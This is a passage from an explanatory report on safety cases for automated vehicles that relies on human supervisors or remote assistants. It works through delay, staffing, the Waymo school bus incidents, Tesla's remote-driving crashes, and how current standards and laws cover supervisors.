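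If the company cannot settle a doubt, it can weaken the claim, restrict where T drives, or ask whoever approves the test to accept the remaining uncertainty. Deleting the row because the rest of the argument looks convincing would defeat the purpose. Bloomfield warns that software can now generate coherent safety cases that nobody properly understands, and that people often don't realize how little they understand something until they have to explain it step by step. A manager who approves T's tests should be able to explain where the 99% came from and what would show it was wrong.

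### How much credit supervision deserves

LaCelle and Hill (2021), of the American research non-profit MITRE, take the most sceptical view. In *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles*, they write that research has shown that "humans make poor safety drivers". They argue that a vehicle that relies on human fallback might be more dangerous than a fully automated one, because drivers need time to regain awareness and lack formal training in their automated systems.

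Those reasons apply better to car owners than to T's supervisors, who have training and no other task. LaCelle and Hill themselves refer to "untrained drivers" earlier in the paper. For the broader statement, they cite Koopman and Osyk's paper, which sets out how a company could make a credible case for supervised testing. LaCelle and Hill's comparison with full automation also depends on which vehicle replaces the supervised one. If T's supervisors miss 1 failure in 50, T has one unmitigated failure every 500,000 miles, compared with one every 10,000 miles without a supervisor. Removing the supervisors would make T safer only if needless interventions were causing more harm than the supervisors prevent by catching failures.

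Brad Templeton, a software engineer who writes about self-driving cars, defends supervised testing in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*. He argues that society already lets teenagers learn on public roads beside an instructor, who often has a second brake pedal, and that what a test car learns can improve a whole fleet rather than one driver. Templeton accepts that testing puts the public at risk and proposes measuring how often supervisors miss a problem. He argues that if the car and its supervisors together are about as safe as an ordinary driver, testing puts the public at no more risk than pizza delivery does.

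The comparison with driving instructors is strongest when the automation is immature. Learners make frequent mistakes, which keeps the instructor attentive, and lessons are short. Templeton concedes that supervising a test car is harder because it lasts much longer, and that supervisors become complacent as the car improves. Templeton also expects the car's errors to be roughly independent of the supervisor's, but they are not independent in scenes that are difficult for both.

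Under Templeton's benchmark, the amount of evidence needed also varies widely with how often the car needs help. Templeton estimates that ordinary drivers have about one injury accident per 2 million miles, and reports that Uber's cars needed help every 13 miles and Google's every 80,000. If every intervention prevented an injury, Google's supervisors could miss 1 in 25 and still match ordinary drivers, which 74 trials without a miss could support. Uber's could miss only 1 in 154,000, which would take about 460,000 such trials. Most interventions do not prevent an injury, but even if only 1 in 100 did, Uber would have needed about 4,600 trials.

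Koopman argues that supervision can make road testing acceptably safe if a company has data to support the claims about alertness, handling and the failure profile. This is the most defensible of the three views because it gives a well-run test programme credit that a badly run one would not get. However, few companies could meet these conditions for a reliability figure as high as 99%.

A company whose supervisors responded successfully in all 30 surprise trials could claim that they mitigate about 90% of failures. To stay within one unmitigated failure per million miles, the automation could fail at most once every 95,000 miles. At that rate, a supervisor would encounter a dangerous failure about once in 19 months of full-time work, and the company would have to show that supervisors still mitigate 90% of failures after waiting that long.

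## Supervisors who are not in the vehicle

If dangerous failures come 19 months apart, putting a supervisor in every vehicle is an expensive way to catch them. Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks have moved supervisors to control rooms, where one employee can help many vehicles. Remote staff do several jobs, and a safety case can rely on each for something different.

| Role | What the person does | Claim the role can support |
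|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Watches one or more vehicles and can order a stop | The person notices problems that develop slowly |
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path while the automation keeps driving | The person resolves a situation that the automation has recognised as difficult |
| Remote driving | Steers and brakes over a radio link | The person moves the vehicle safely at a speed that suits the delay |

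None of these supervisors would reliably save the pedestrian on route R. If vehicle T fails to recognise the pedestrian, nothing triggers a request for help, so a remote assistant never learns of the problem. A monitor who divides their attention equally among four vehicles has about a 1 in 4 chance of looking at T when the 1.3-second window opens. A remote driver might be watching, but would see the pedestrian late and brake late.

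In early 2026, seven developers answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Aurora (2026) wrote that its trucks must stay safe even if nobody responds to a request for assistance. Waymo told Markey that its assistants do not continuously monitor vehicles and that it did not design help requests for avoiding collisions in real time.

Moving the supervisor out of T therefore means relying much more on the automation. With a supervisor in the seat, T's latest release meets the company's risk limit if the supervisor catches 99% of dangerous failures. If the failures are all silent, a remote assistant catches none of them, so T has to become 100 times more reliable before the supervisor can leave.

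*Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) studied the move from a safety driver to a remote operator for Project Endeavour, a British programme to speed up the adoption of automated vehicles. Test vehicles at the time carried a safety driver and a test assistant. The British code of practice allowed a company to replace the safety driver with a remote operator who had the same level of oversight, but the researchers found it unclear how a company might demonstrate this. They also noted that safety cases with a driver on board had concentrated on operational safety, and that removing the driver would require more attention to the safety of the related systems.

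### Distance travelled during the delay

Suppose a remote driver supervises T over a link with a round-trip delay of 0.5 seconds, the time for the picture to reach the control room and the command to return. At 50 km/h, T travels 6.9 metres during that delay, not including the distance it travels while the driver reacts.

The table adds different delays to the 1.2 seconds that T's supervisor needs to reach full braking. The delays are double the one-way figures two developers have given.

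| Round-trip delay | Distance T travels during it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | T stops 1.7 m short of the pedestrian |
| 0.3 s (Waymo's median for US staff) | 4.2 m | T hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h |
| 0.5 s (Waymo's median for staff abroad) | 6.9 m | T hits the pedestrian at about 31 km/h |
| 1.0 s (May Mobility's worst case) | 13.9 m | T hits the pedestrian at about 47 km/h |

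Neither company drives vehicles over its link, so the table shows only what would happen if somebody used such a link for emergency braking. To make up for a 0.5-second delay, T would have to start its normal braking at 37 metres instead of 32. That would still be too late whenever the delay was longer, which would be half the time if 0.5 seconds were the median.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the developers' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

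Delay affects assistance differently, because the vehicle has often stopped and the danger is that the scene changes before the answer arrives. If an answer takes five seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s has moved 7 metres since T sent its question. The time the assistant takes to look and decide matters more than Waymo's longer delay to staff abroad, which Markey's office criticises but which adds only 0.2 seconds to the round trip. Waymo describes the total response time only as "a matter of seconds".

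### A goal tree for remote assistance

The tree below is the argument rewritten for a version of T with nobody at the wheel. Its numbering continues from T's earlier tree, and its limits are invented.

- G1 (goal): Automation failures in test vehicle T pose an acceptably low risk on route R.
  - C6 (context): Nobody in T can drive it; remote assistants answer its requests.
  - G8 (goal): T avoids collisions without help from a person.
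    - Sn13: Failure rate in tests with a supervisor in the seat.
  - G9 (goal): T recognises when it needs help and stays safe while it waits.
    - Sn14: Share of difficult scenes in the driving logs in which T requested help.
  - G10 (goal): Remote assistants give T a correct answer in time.
    - G10.1 (goal, connection): The link works along the whole of route R.
      - Sn15: Signal measurements at different times of day.
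    - G10.2 (goal, delay): The assistant's picture is never more than 0.5 seconds old.
      - Sn16: Delay records, including the slowest 1%.
    - G10.3 (goal, video quality): The assistant can see whatever the question depends on.
      - Sn17: Scores on questions about scenes recorded in rain and low sun.
    - G10.4 (goal, vehicles per person): An assistant is free within 10 seconds of any request.
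      - Sn18: Waiting times, including simulated surges.
    - G10.5 (goal, situational awareness): The assistant understands the scene before answering.
      - Sn19: Error rate in a re-examined sample of real answers.
  - G11 (goal): A wrong or outdated answer does not lead T into a dangerous action.
    - Sn20: Results of tests with deliberately wrong answers.
  - G12 (goal, fallback): T reaches a minimal risk condition by itself if the link fails or nobody answers.
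    - Sn21: Results of tests that cut the link at each stage of a request.

A remote driver would also need G2 to G5 from the earlier tree, with the round-trip delay included in every time limit.

G10 and G11 together determine how often bad advice causes a dangerous action:

dangerous actions per mile = requests per mile × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers that T accepts

Suppose T sends assistants one question every 100 miles for which a wrong answer would be dangerous, and they get 1 in 1,000 of these questions wrong. T then receives a wrong answer every 100,000 miles. To stay within one dangerous action per million miles, it would have to reject 9 out of 10 of these wrong answers, even if the automation never failed in any other way.

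Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for a real fleet, because all seven developers declined to tell Markey how often their vehicles get help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. It also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its automation, since the vehicle resolves most of them before anyone answers. This objection is reasonable, but Waymo could avoid it by counting only the answers its vehicles act on.

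A company can test G10.5 far more easily than the claim that a supervisor in the seat notices silent failures. Every answer leaves a record, and Waymo says it logs and regularly audits its assistants' interactions. By the formula for clean runs, 2,995 randomly sampled answers without an error would support a limit of 1 wrong answer in 1,000. But the auditors need better information than the assistant had, because someone who checks an answer against the same blurred video may repeat the mistake.

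### Understanding a scene through a screen

A supervisor in T has usually watched the street for some time before anything goes wrong, but a remote assistant may see it for the first time when the request arrives. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) examined how long people need to build awareness from a remote scene and whether presenting the scene differently helps.

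In one of Mutzenich's experiments, participants answered questions about 16 driving videos, with or without a rear-view picture and with or without sound. They showed worse awareness with the rear-view picture. In another experiment, people viewed 360-degree videos on a screen or in a headset and performed a task that required a quick choice. They were faster and more accurate with the headset.

These results are a reason not to assume that another camera feed makes assistants better informed. They do not establish a time limit for T, because its assistants would be answering different questions with different equipment. T could find its own limit by showing assistants recorded requests for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and scoring their answers. If accuracy kept improving up to 10 seconds, encouraging assistants to answer in 5 seconds would undermine G10.5. Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness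 and handling time, so it has to make sure that measuring handling time does not make their answers less correct.

### How many vehicles per person

The table combines the letters with follow-up answers that Markey's office collected.

| Developer | Remote driving | One-way delay | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
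| Motional | No | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | About 60 days of training |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | All staff for US vehicles in the US |
| Tesla | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Not given | About 7.5 hours of active work per shift |
| Waymo | No | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | About 70 people on duty |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | Several US centres |

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines emerged at a Senate hearing. These staff make up about half of its assistants. Waymo treats its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures of 3,000 vehicles in the fleet and 70 people on duty. That is about 43 vehicles per person, although not every vehicle is on the road at once.

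The ratio alone does not show whether G10.4 is true. Suppose each vehicle sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. An assistant assigned to 43 particular vehicles would be busy 36% of the time, so a new request would often have to wait. If all 70 assistants shared 3,000 vehicles, an average of 25 would be busy at any time, and a request would almost never wait.

That holds only if vehicles need help at different times. If a power cut disabled a city's traffic lights and 500 vehicles sent requests at once, the last would wait about four minutes for an answer. Zoox told Markey that it monitors the workload and can activate more staff or reduce the number of available robotaxis. A safety case should include evidence that these measures work quickly enough in a surge.

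### When the link fails

Several developers say their vehicles can reach a safe state without a connection. Waymo's vehicles look for a place to pull over, and Aurora's trucks can leave the freeway. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can reach safety without the advice it asked for. The objection is strongest when the same event cuts the connection and keeps the vehicle from reaching safety. A large crowd might overload the mobile network and block the road, leaving T without an answer and unable to find a safe place to stop.

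Stopping on a fast road can itself be dangerous. Waymo has a tool that lets an assistant prompt a stopped vehicle to move out of a traffic lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph. When Waymo wrote its letter, it had used the tool only in training.

Losing the link is more serious during remote driving. If T were moving at 50 km/h, took 0.5 seconds to recognise the loss and then braked normally, it would travel 39 metres without a human driver. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it would travel less than 6 metres.

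### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

Developers generally say the automation remains responsible for safety because it keeps driving and can reject advice. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

Koopman replies in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that what matters is whether an assistant's decision can hurt someone. Assistants may have to judge what a traffic signal shows, whether a shape in the road is a person, or whether a vehicle can safely move after a crash. Koopman regards these as driving decisions, even though the assistant has no steering wheel. In January 2024, a Waymo vehicle drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, and a moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the vehicle.

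The two sides agree on more than it seems. Koopman prefers to hold the manufacturer accountable whenever the computer is driving, even if the computer accepts bad advice. They disagree over whether assistants have a role in safety. If assistants do, a company has to provide evidence about their training, awareness and error rate, as for any other part of the safety case.

Developers' assurance that the vehicle will refuse bad advice is convincing when the vehicle can check the advice itself, but weak when it can't. If a remote assistant suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the vehicle can detect the cyclist and wait. But if low sun has washed out the image of a traffic light and the vehicle asks the assistant whether the light is red, it may have no independent way to check the answer, although it can still check that the junction is clear.

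Tests with obstacles in the suggested path would therefore support only part of G11. For questions about lights and signs, the company could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that allows T to move. The second assistant would help less if both had to judge from the same poor picture.

Assistants also make decisions after crashes. When a Waymo vehicle hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had already walked clear and reported minor injuries. Koopman describes a much worse case in San Francisco, where a Cruise robotaxi misclassified a crash and began to pull over, dragging a pedestrian trapped underneath. The vehicle had alerted its control room but did not wait for a response. An assistant could have prevented the dragging, or caused it by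 approving the same manoeuvre without noticing the pedestrian.

Waymo says its vehicles are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not a person confirms the maneuver. A safety case for that design needs evidence that the vehicle can rule out a trapped pedestrian before it moves.

### The school bus cases

The clearest recent test of the dispute occurred in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, when a school bus stopped to pick up students with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo vehicle with nobody inside was the first to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

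No crash occurred, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB account is preliminary and does not yet give a probable cause, but it establishes that an assistant gave a wrong answer and that the automation then acted illegally and dangerously. This supports Koopman's claim that assistants affect safety and is strong evidence against a claim like G11.

Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. Delay seems unlikely to explain the answer, because the stop arms were still extended when the vehicle drove off and should have been visible even in a picture a few hundred milliseconds old. The assistant was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against using staff abroad. Poor video, a hurried look or a misunderstanding of the question could each explain the answer, and each would need a different remedy.

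Remote staff do not account for all of the school bus violations, however. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an evaluation after a Waymo vehicle failed to stay stopped for a school bus in Atlanta in September 2025. In November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cited 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), describes a defect in the automation that could cause vehicles stopped for a school bus to set off again before the bus's signals ended.

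Waymo had already updated the vehicles' software when it filed the recall in December, but the school bus safety violations continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case in Austin on 25 March 2026. On 9 November, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy for 2,895 vehicles was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the vehicles.

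For a safety case, this means checking the software and the assistants together. If the software recognized buses better, the vehicle would ask fewer questions, but it could still receive a wrong answer when it did ask. After each update, the company would have to repeat the tests behind Sn20 and, in those tests, have assistants wrongly tell the vehicle that a bus's signals are off. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB to need 12 to 24 months to reach its final findings.

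### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla allows its remote staff to drive. According to Tesla's letter, they can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and only after other options have failed. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) counts five crashes with a remote operator in control.

In July 2025, a remote operator took over a car in Austin after an employee inside could not get it to proceed, and drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. A crash report to NHTSA describes another takeover in Austin, in January 2026, that ended in a collision at 9 mph with no reported injuries. Both speeds are below the 10 mph limit in Tesla's letter. Such a limit makes a crash less severe, but it is not evidence that the operator can see where the vehicle is going.

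In August 2026, an operator in Dallas was trying to free a car from between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV when the car touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph. At that speed, the car moves only 9 centimetres in half a second. Delay could still matter in such a tight gap, but the operator may have been unable to judge the clearance on a screen, which would be a failure of G10.3, video quality, in the tree for T.

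Lambert notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is expected because takeovers without a crash would not normally appear there. Five crashes would be alarming in 50 takeovers but might be acceptable in 50,000 at these speeds. Tesla has not published the number of takeovers, so nobody outside the company can calculate the crash rate.

There is also little public evidence about how many robotaxis each Tesla supervisor can safely oversee. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* that a former manager has sued Tesla, accusing it of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis. This is an allegation, but it concerns the same question as G10.4. Tesla could answer that question with records of workload and waiting times.

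Tesla has reduced supervision inside its cars. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported in August that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. A month earlier, the company cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Even if none of those miles included a serious crash, the 95% upper limit on the serious-crash rate would be about one per 127,000 miles. Templeton estimates that ordinary drivers have one injury accident per 2 million miles, so Tesla would need about 6 million miles without an injury accident to show with 95% confidence that its cars do at least as well.

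## What standards, laws and developers' safety cases say about supervisors

Whether anyone outside the company has to read vehicle T's safety case depends on where T drives and whether it is a prototype or a product. As of late 2026, the most demanding rules about safety cases apply to vehicles that need no supervisor, while most rules about supervisors require training and a driving licence. A company that argues that its supervisors are alert, handle failures well and face failures that a person can catch usually does so voluntarily.

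### UL 4600 and the unsupervised vehicle

UL 4600 is an American standard for building and assessing safety cases for autonomous vehicles. Koopman was its principal author, and UL (2023) is the current edition. The standard requires an argument rather than a set of procedures, which seems to suit T, but its scope assumes that the vehicle operates "without human supervision and without expectation of human intervention", according to the catalogue of ANSI, the American standards institute. People count as contributors to safety only outside normal operation, such as during maintenance.

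The exclusion dates from the first edition of UL 4600, which gave no guidance on human supervision and left out handoffs between safety drivers and the automation, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. That edition also set no pass/fail criteria for safety. T's engineers could use the standard's methods for G6 (the failure profile), but a safety case could follow UL 4600 closely and contain nothing about G4 (alertness) or G5 (handling).

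Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard covers the Level 3 functions that do not involve the driver. The manufacturer of a Level 3 car could therefore use UL 4600 to argue that the car drives safely between takeovers, but would need a separate argument that the driver responds to a takeover request.

It is harder to tell whether UL 4600 covers remote assistance. Its scope assumes that nobody has to intervene to make up for the vehicle's limited ability to interpret its surroundings, but an assistant who tells a vehicle whether a school bus has its signals on is doing that. A company that relies on such answers should not treat conformance with UL 4600 as evidence that its assistants answer correctly.

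According to Safe Autonomy, a company does not have to hire UL or any other outside firm to assess whether it conforms to the standard. It can therefore conform without showing its safety case to anyone outside the company.

ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, gives guidance on designing and validating Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Its subject is also the automation, so it could help T's engineers find and test failures, but they would need other sources of evidence about the human supervisor.

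### Standards for test drivers

SAE J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (SAE International, 2020), covers T's supervisor. It gives guidance on training test drivers and on testing Level 3 to Level 5 prototypes on public roads. It covers only test drivers inside the vehicle, so it does not apply to remote driving, and it does not cover the evaluation of production vehicles.

SAE International's *J3018* (2020) describes plans to incorporate the test driver practice from AVSC, an industry consortium, and to reclassify J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice. The changes would give the material on selection, training and oversight more weight, but following it would still be voluntary.

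Both documents are relevant to alertness and handling, and the fault-injection exercises that AVSC recommends could supply evidence for T's tree. But a safety-case goal can still be false after everybody has followed a training procedure, so neither document replaces an argument about the failure profile. J3018 assumes that developers used standardised methods to build the prototype. In T's tree, this would appear as an assumption beside G3, with no evidence below it.

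British guidance comes closer to connecting safety cases with advice on supervisors. PAS 1881, a specification from the standards body BSI, sets requirements for the safety case behind an automated vehicle trial. PAS 1884 is a guide to safety operators, BSI's term for the supervisors, and covers how to select, train and manage them. A company could use PAS 1881 to structure its argument and PAS 1884 for some of the evidence under G4 and G5. Neither document gives the probability that a supervisor will miss a failure, so the company would still have to stage failures and count how many its supervisors miss.

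The 2025 ISO specification ISO/TS 5283-1 offers useful vocabulary for Level 2 production cars. iTeh's summary, *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), lists three parts of driver readiness: availability, engagement in the driving task, and intention to intervene. Gaze recordings don't capture intention, as with the Volvo employees who watched an obstacle and waited for the car to act. Because the specification separates engagement from intention, a company has a reason to measure both. However, it sets no technical requirements for driver monitoring, so a carmaker could adopt its terms without measuring either.

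### Approval rules for cars on sale

In June 2026, the UN forum adopted its driverless vehicle rules in two forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reported that the secretary of the UN working group told AFP to expect them to take effect in January 2027.

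Under these rules the manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system, and monitor performance after launch. Connected Automated Driving adds that the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's guide to the regulation, explains that some features need a fallback user who resumes control on request, while others need nobody. The system must verify that the user is ready before it hands over control. If no user is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a stop.

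This makes the argument different from the one for vehicle T. Suppose a Level 3 car issues a takeover request every 1,000 miles and its user ignores 1 request in 20. That leaves 50 unanswered requests per million miles. To stay within one dangerous outcome per million miles, the car must stop safely in 49 of those 50 cases. The manufacturer can test that on a track without knowing much about the user's attention. T's company cannot rely on a similar fallback, because T does not detect its own failure when it overlooks a pedestrian.

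*ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE's proposal to the drafters, says the guidance should make clear that features must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules, whether or not they have a fallback user.

The readiness check covers part of G4. An amendment recorded in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) shows that one of the check's criteria concerns whether the user is looking at the area relevant to driving. (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the forum.) Gaze alone cannot prove readiness, so a manufacturer would make a better case by also testing whether users who pass the check go on to drive safely.

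Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as relying on safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics, so someone has to judge the safety argument. Under Regulation No. 185, the authority that grants the approval does this. The session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence also apply to countries that merely receive an approval, and that the British representative replied that they do not. The officials who grant an approval may therefore be the only ones with a duty to understand a safety case that many countries rely on. The Nimrod safety case shows how much can go wrong when readers do not challenge a safety argument.

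Officials and companies are still working out what makes a safety case convincing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the first workshop on putting the rules into practice took place on 15 October 2026, and its tasks include exchanging interpretations and proposing amendments.

In the United States, no authority approves cars before sale, because manufacturers certify their own compliance. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a valid safety case and safe interactions with the user among the draft's requirements. But each country has to adopt the regulation into its own law, and a country that decides it cannot do so only has to notify the UN forum and explain why. Until the United States adopts the regulation, the UN vote does not require American developers to submit a safety case.

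The European Union approves fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated on 24 March 2026. According to its first recital, driver availability monitoring should not apply to such vehicles. That is sensible when there is no driver, but it also means that the regulation does not address a supervisor's alertness. The 2022 text does provide for a remote operator who may help the vehicle but may not drive it, so it is relevant only to G10 in T's argument, the goal about remote assistants' answers.

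Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. T with its supervisor therefore could not qualify as autonomous, however good the evidence about that supervisor. The Act allows a "user-in-charge", who may have to take over after a request, and generally protects that person from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. Responsibility passes to the company the government has authorised. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

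### Partly automated cars

Level 2 cars need a supervisor whenever they are in use, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the rules for approving them. It entered into force on 22 September 2024, and the UN forum has since endorsed rules that let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objects to that change. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* argues that drivers become less attentive as the systems improve, yet the human "remains 100% legally responsible for every action the vehicle takes". Legal responsibility gives drivers a motive to pay attention, but a safety case cannot use it as evidence that they do.

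In the Volvo experiment, drivers the car reminded to hold the wheel crashed about as often as drivers it reminded only to watch the road, so the evidence for requiring hands on the wheel is weaker than the objection implies. Keeping hands on the wheel may help in other situations, such as a sudden steering fault. But banning hands-off driving would not by itself solve the larger problem, which is that drivers expect the car to act. The maker of a hands-off car should have to show how many drivers respond when the car fails to brake without warning.

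### Rules for testing on public roads

Britain's code of practice for trials is the nearest thing to an official request for T's goal tree. British law requires a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready, able and willing to take control. Under the code, a company should also write a safety case before the trial and publish a shortened version. The code is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal, but after a crash a court might take into account that the company ignored it.

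California's rules are procedural. To test with a driver, a company has long needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Its test drivers must be able to take over immediately, have a good driving record and complete a training programme that the company describes to the department. These conditions support G4 and G5 as AVSC's practice does. They would not have revealed the problem with Uber's supervisor in Tempe, who had good training and a good record.

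The California DMV's *Statement of reasons for the modified regulatory text* supports replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect the driving task. Stakeholders had argued that disengagement reports led to burdensome over-reporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The new reports would still omit failures that nobody noticed, unless the DMV also required companies to search their driving logs for them.

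In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary federal programme in which an independent assessor would review a participant's safety case. A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would make safety cases compulsory for automated driving systems. Either would improve on requiring training alone, but a law requiring a safety case for the automation does not automatically require one for the supervisor. For a test vehicle like T, the law would have to explicitly require that the case cover the supervisor too.

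### Minneapolis and the compulsory supervisor

In September 2026, four members of the Minneapolis City Council proposed that every commercial autonomous vehicle carry a licensed driver in the driver's seat and that companies obtain a licence from the city. Timar-Wilcox (2026), in *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars*, reports that the sponsors wanted to protect traffic safety and the jobs of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, reports that the driver, called a "safety monitor", would have earned at least the minimum wage and had "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration".

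The council approved the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, Longworth (2026) reported the next day in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*. An attempt to override the veto failed on 15 October by 7 votes to 5, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports that an override needs nine votes and that the supporters intend to try again.

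None of the reported conditions would have required evidence that monitors are effective. The ordinance turned assumption A1 in T's tree, that somebody sits in the driver's seat, into a legal duty. Access to the controls is a small part of G2. The council would have had no figures on how often monitors notice a failure, no reported limit on their hours, and no argument about whether the failures leave a person enough time to respond.

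That omission matters more as the automation improves. If T's automation failed dangerously once in a million miles, a monitor would meet such a failure about once in 17 years of full-time work. Some monitors would still catch it, and each catch might save a life, but some would also take over needlessly. The ordinance provided no way to find out whether the needless takeovers would do more harm than the catches would prevent.

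Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban on autonomous vehicles", and Frey also called it a back-door ban. The label is fair economically, since a robotaxi with a paid driver loses much of its commercial purpose. Rogelberg also cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's vehicles had a lower crash involvement rate than human-driven cars. The study is a good reason to doubt that driverless cars need a monitor to match ordinary drivers, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would make them safer still, because nobody compared Waymo's cars with the same cars plus a monitor.

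The House text of a Minnesota bill went slightly further in its wording. It would have required a safety operator in the vehicle with the "ability at all times to monitor the performance of the vehicle" and intervene. A strict regulator could read that as requiring evidence that the operator pays attention, while a lenient one could accept a seat from which the operator can see what the vehicle is doing. The legislature considered rules for autonomous vehicles in 2026 but passed none.

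The table compares how much of T's supervisor argument the main rules would cover.

| Rule | Alertness | Handling | Failure profile | Argument or procedure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Out of scope | Out of scope | For unsupervised driving | Argument | An assessor, who need not be an outside firm |
| SAE J3018 and AVSC | Selection, training, oversight | Training | Mostly assumed | Procedure | The company |
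| PAS 1881 with PAS 1884 | Yes | Yes | As part of trial risk | Argument and procedures | The company, or whoever it has to persuade |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Readiness for a requested takeover | The car must stop if nobody responds | For the automation | Argument | The authority that grants approval |
| EU 2022/1426 | No driver to monitor | Remote help only | For the automation | Safety assessment and tests | The approval authority |
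| British trialling code | Yes | Yes | As part of trial risk | Argument, as guidance | Nobody by law |
| California test permit | Training and driving record | Training | Reports after the event | Procedure | The state |
| Minneapolis ordinance (vetoed) | Presence only | Access to controls | No | Neither | The city, through a licence |

### What developers have published

Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, had no formal safety plan when its car killed Elaine Herzberg. It later published a safety case framework as a goal structure. Aurora bought the unit in 2021 and published its own framework the same year. Both frameworks begin with the claim that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads and divide it under five headings: the vehicles should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.

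These headings suit a driverless vehicle better than a supervised one. An author could put a test driver's skill under "proficient" and the driver's response to a broken sensor under "fail-safe". A silent failure does not fit well under either, because nothing has broken and the vehicle is not driving proficiently. A company using this structure for T would do well to keep detection, understanding and mitigation in one branch, so that a reviewer can follow a single failure from its first sign until the car stops.

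Waymo described its approach to safety cases in a 2023 paper. The overall claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and much of the paper is about how the company decides that its case is good enough. Waymo has published more about its supervisors than most developers have about theirs, mainly in its fatigue framework. An outsider can use the framework to judge whether the procedures are sensible, but it does not give the share of silent failures that supervisors miss.

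Edge Case Research, a safety company that Koopman co-founded, published the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework in 2024. The framework is a set of strategies and argument templates for the whole industry, and the company presents it as a way to put UL 4600 into practice. It could save T's engineers a good deal of work, but they should first check that every template they use has room for a supervisor, because UL 4600 is written for vehicles without one.

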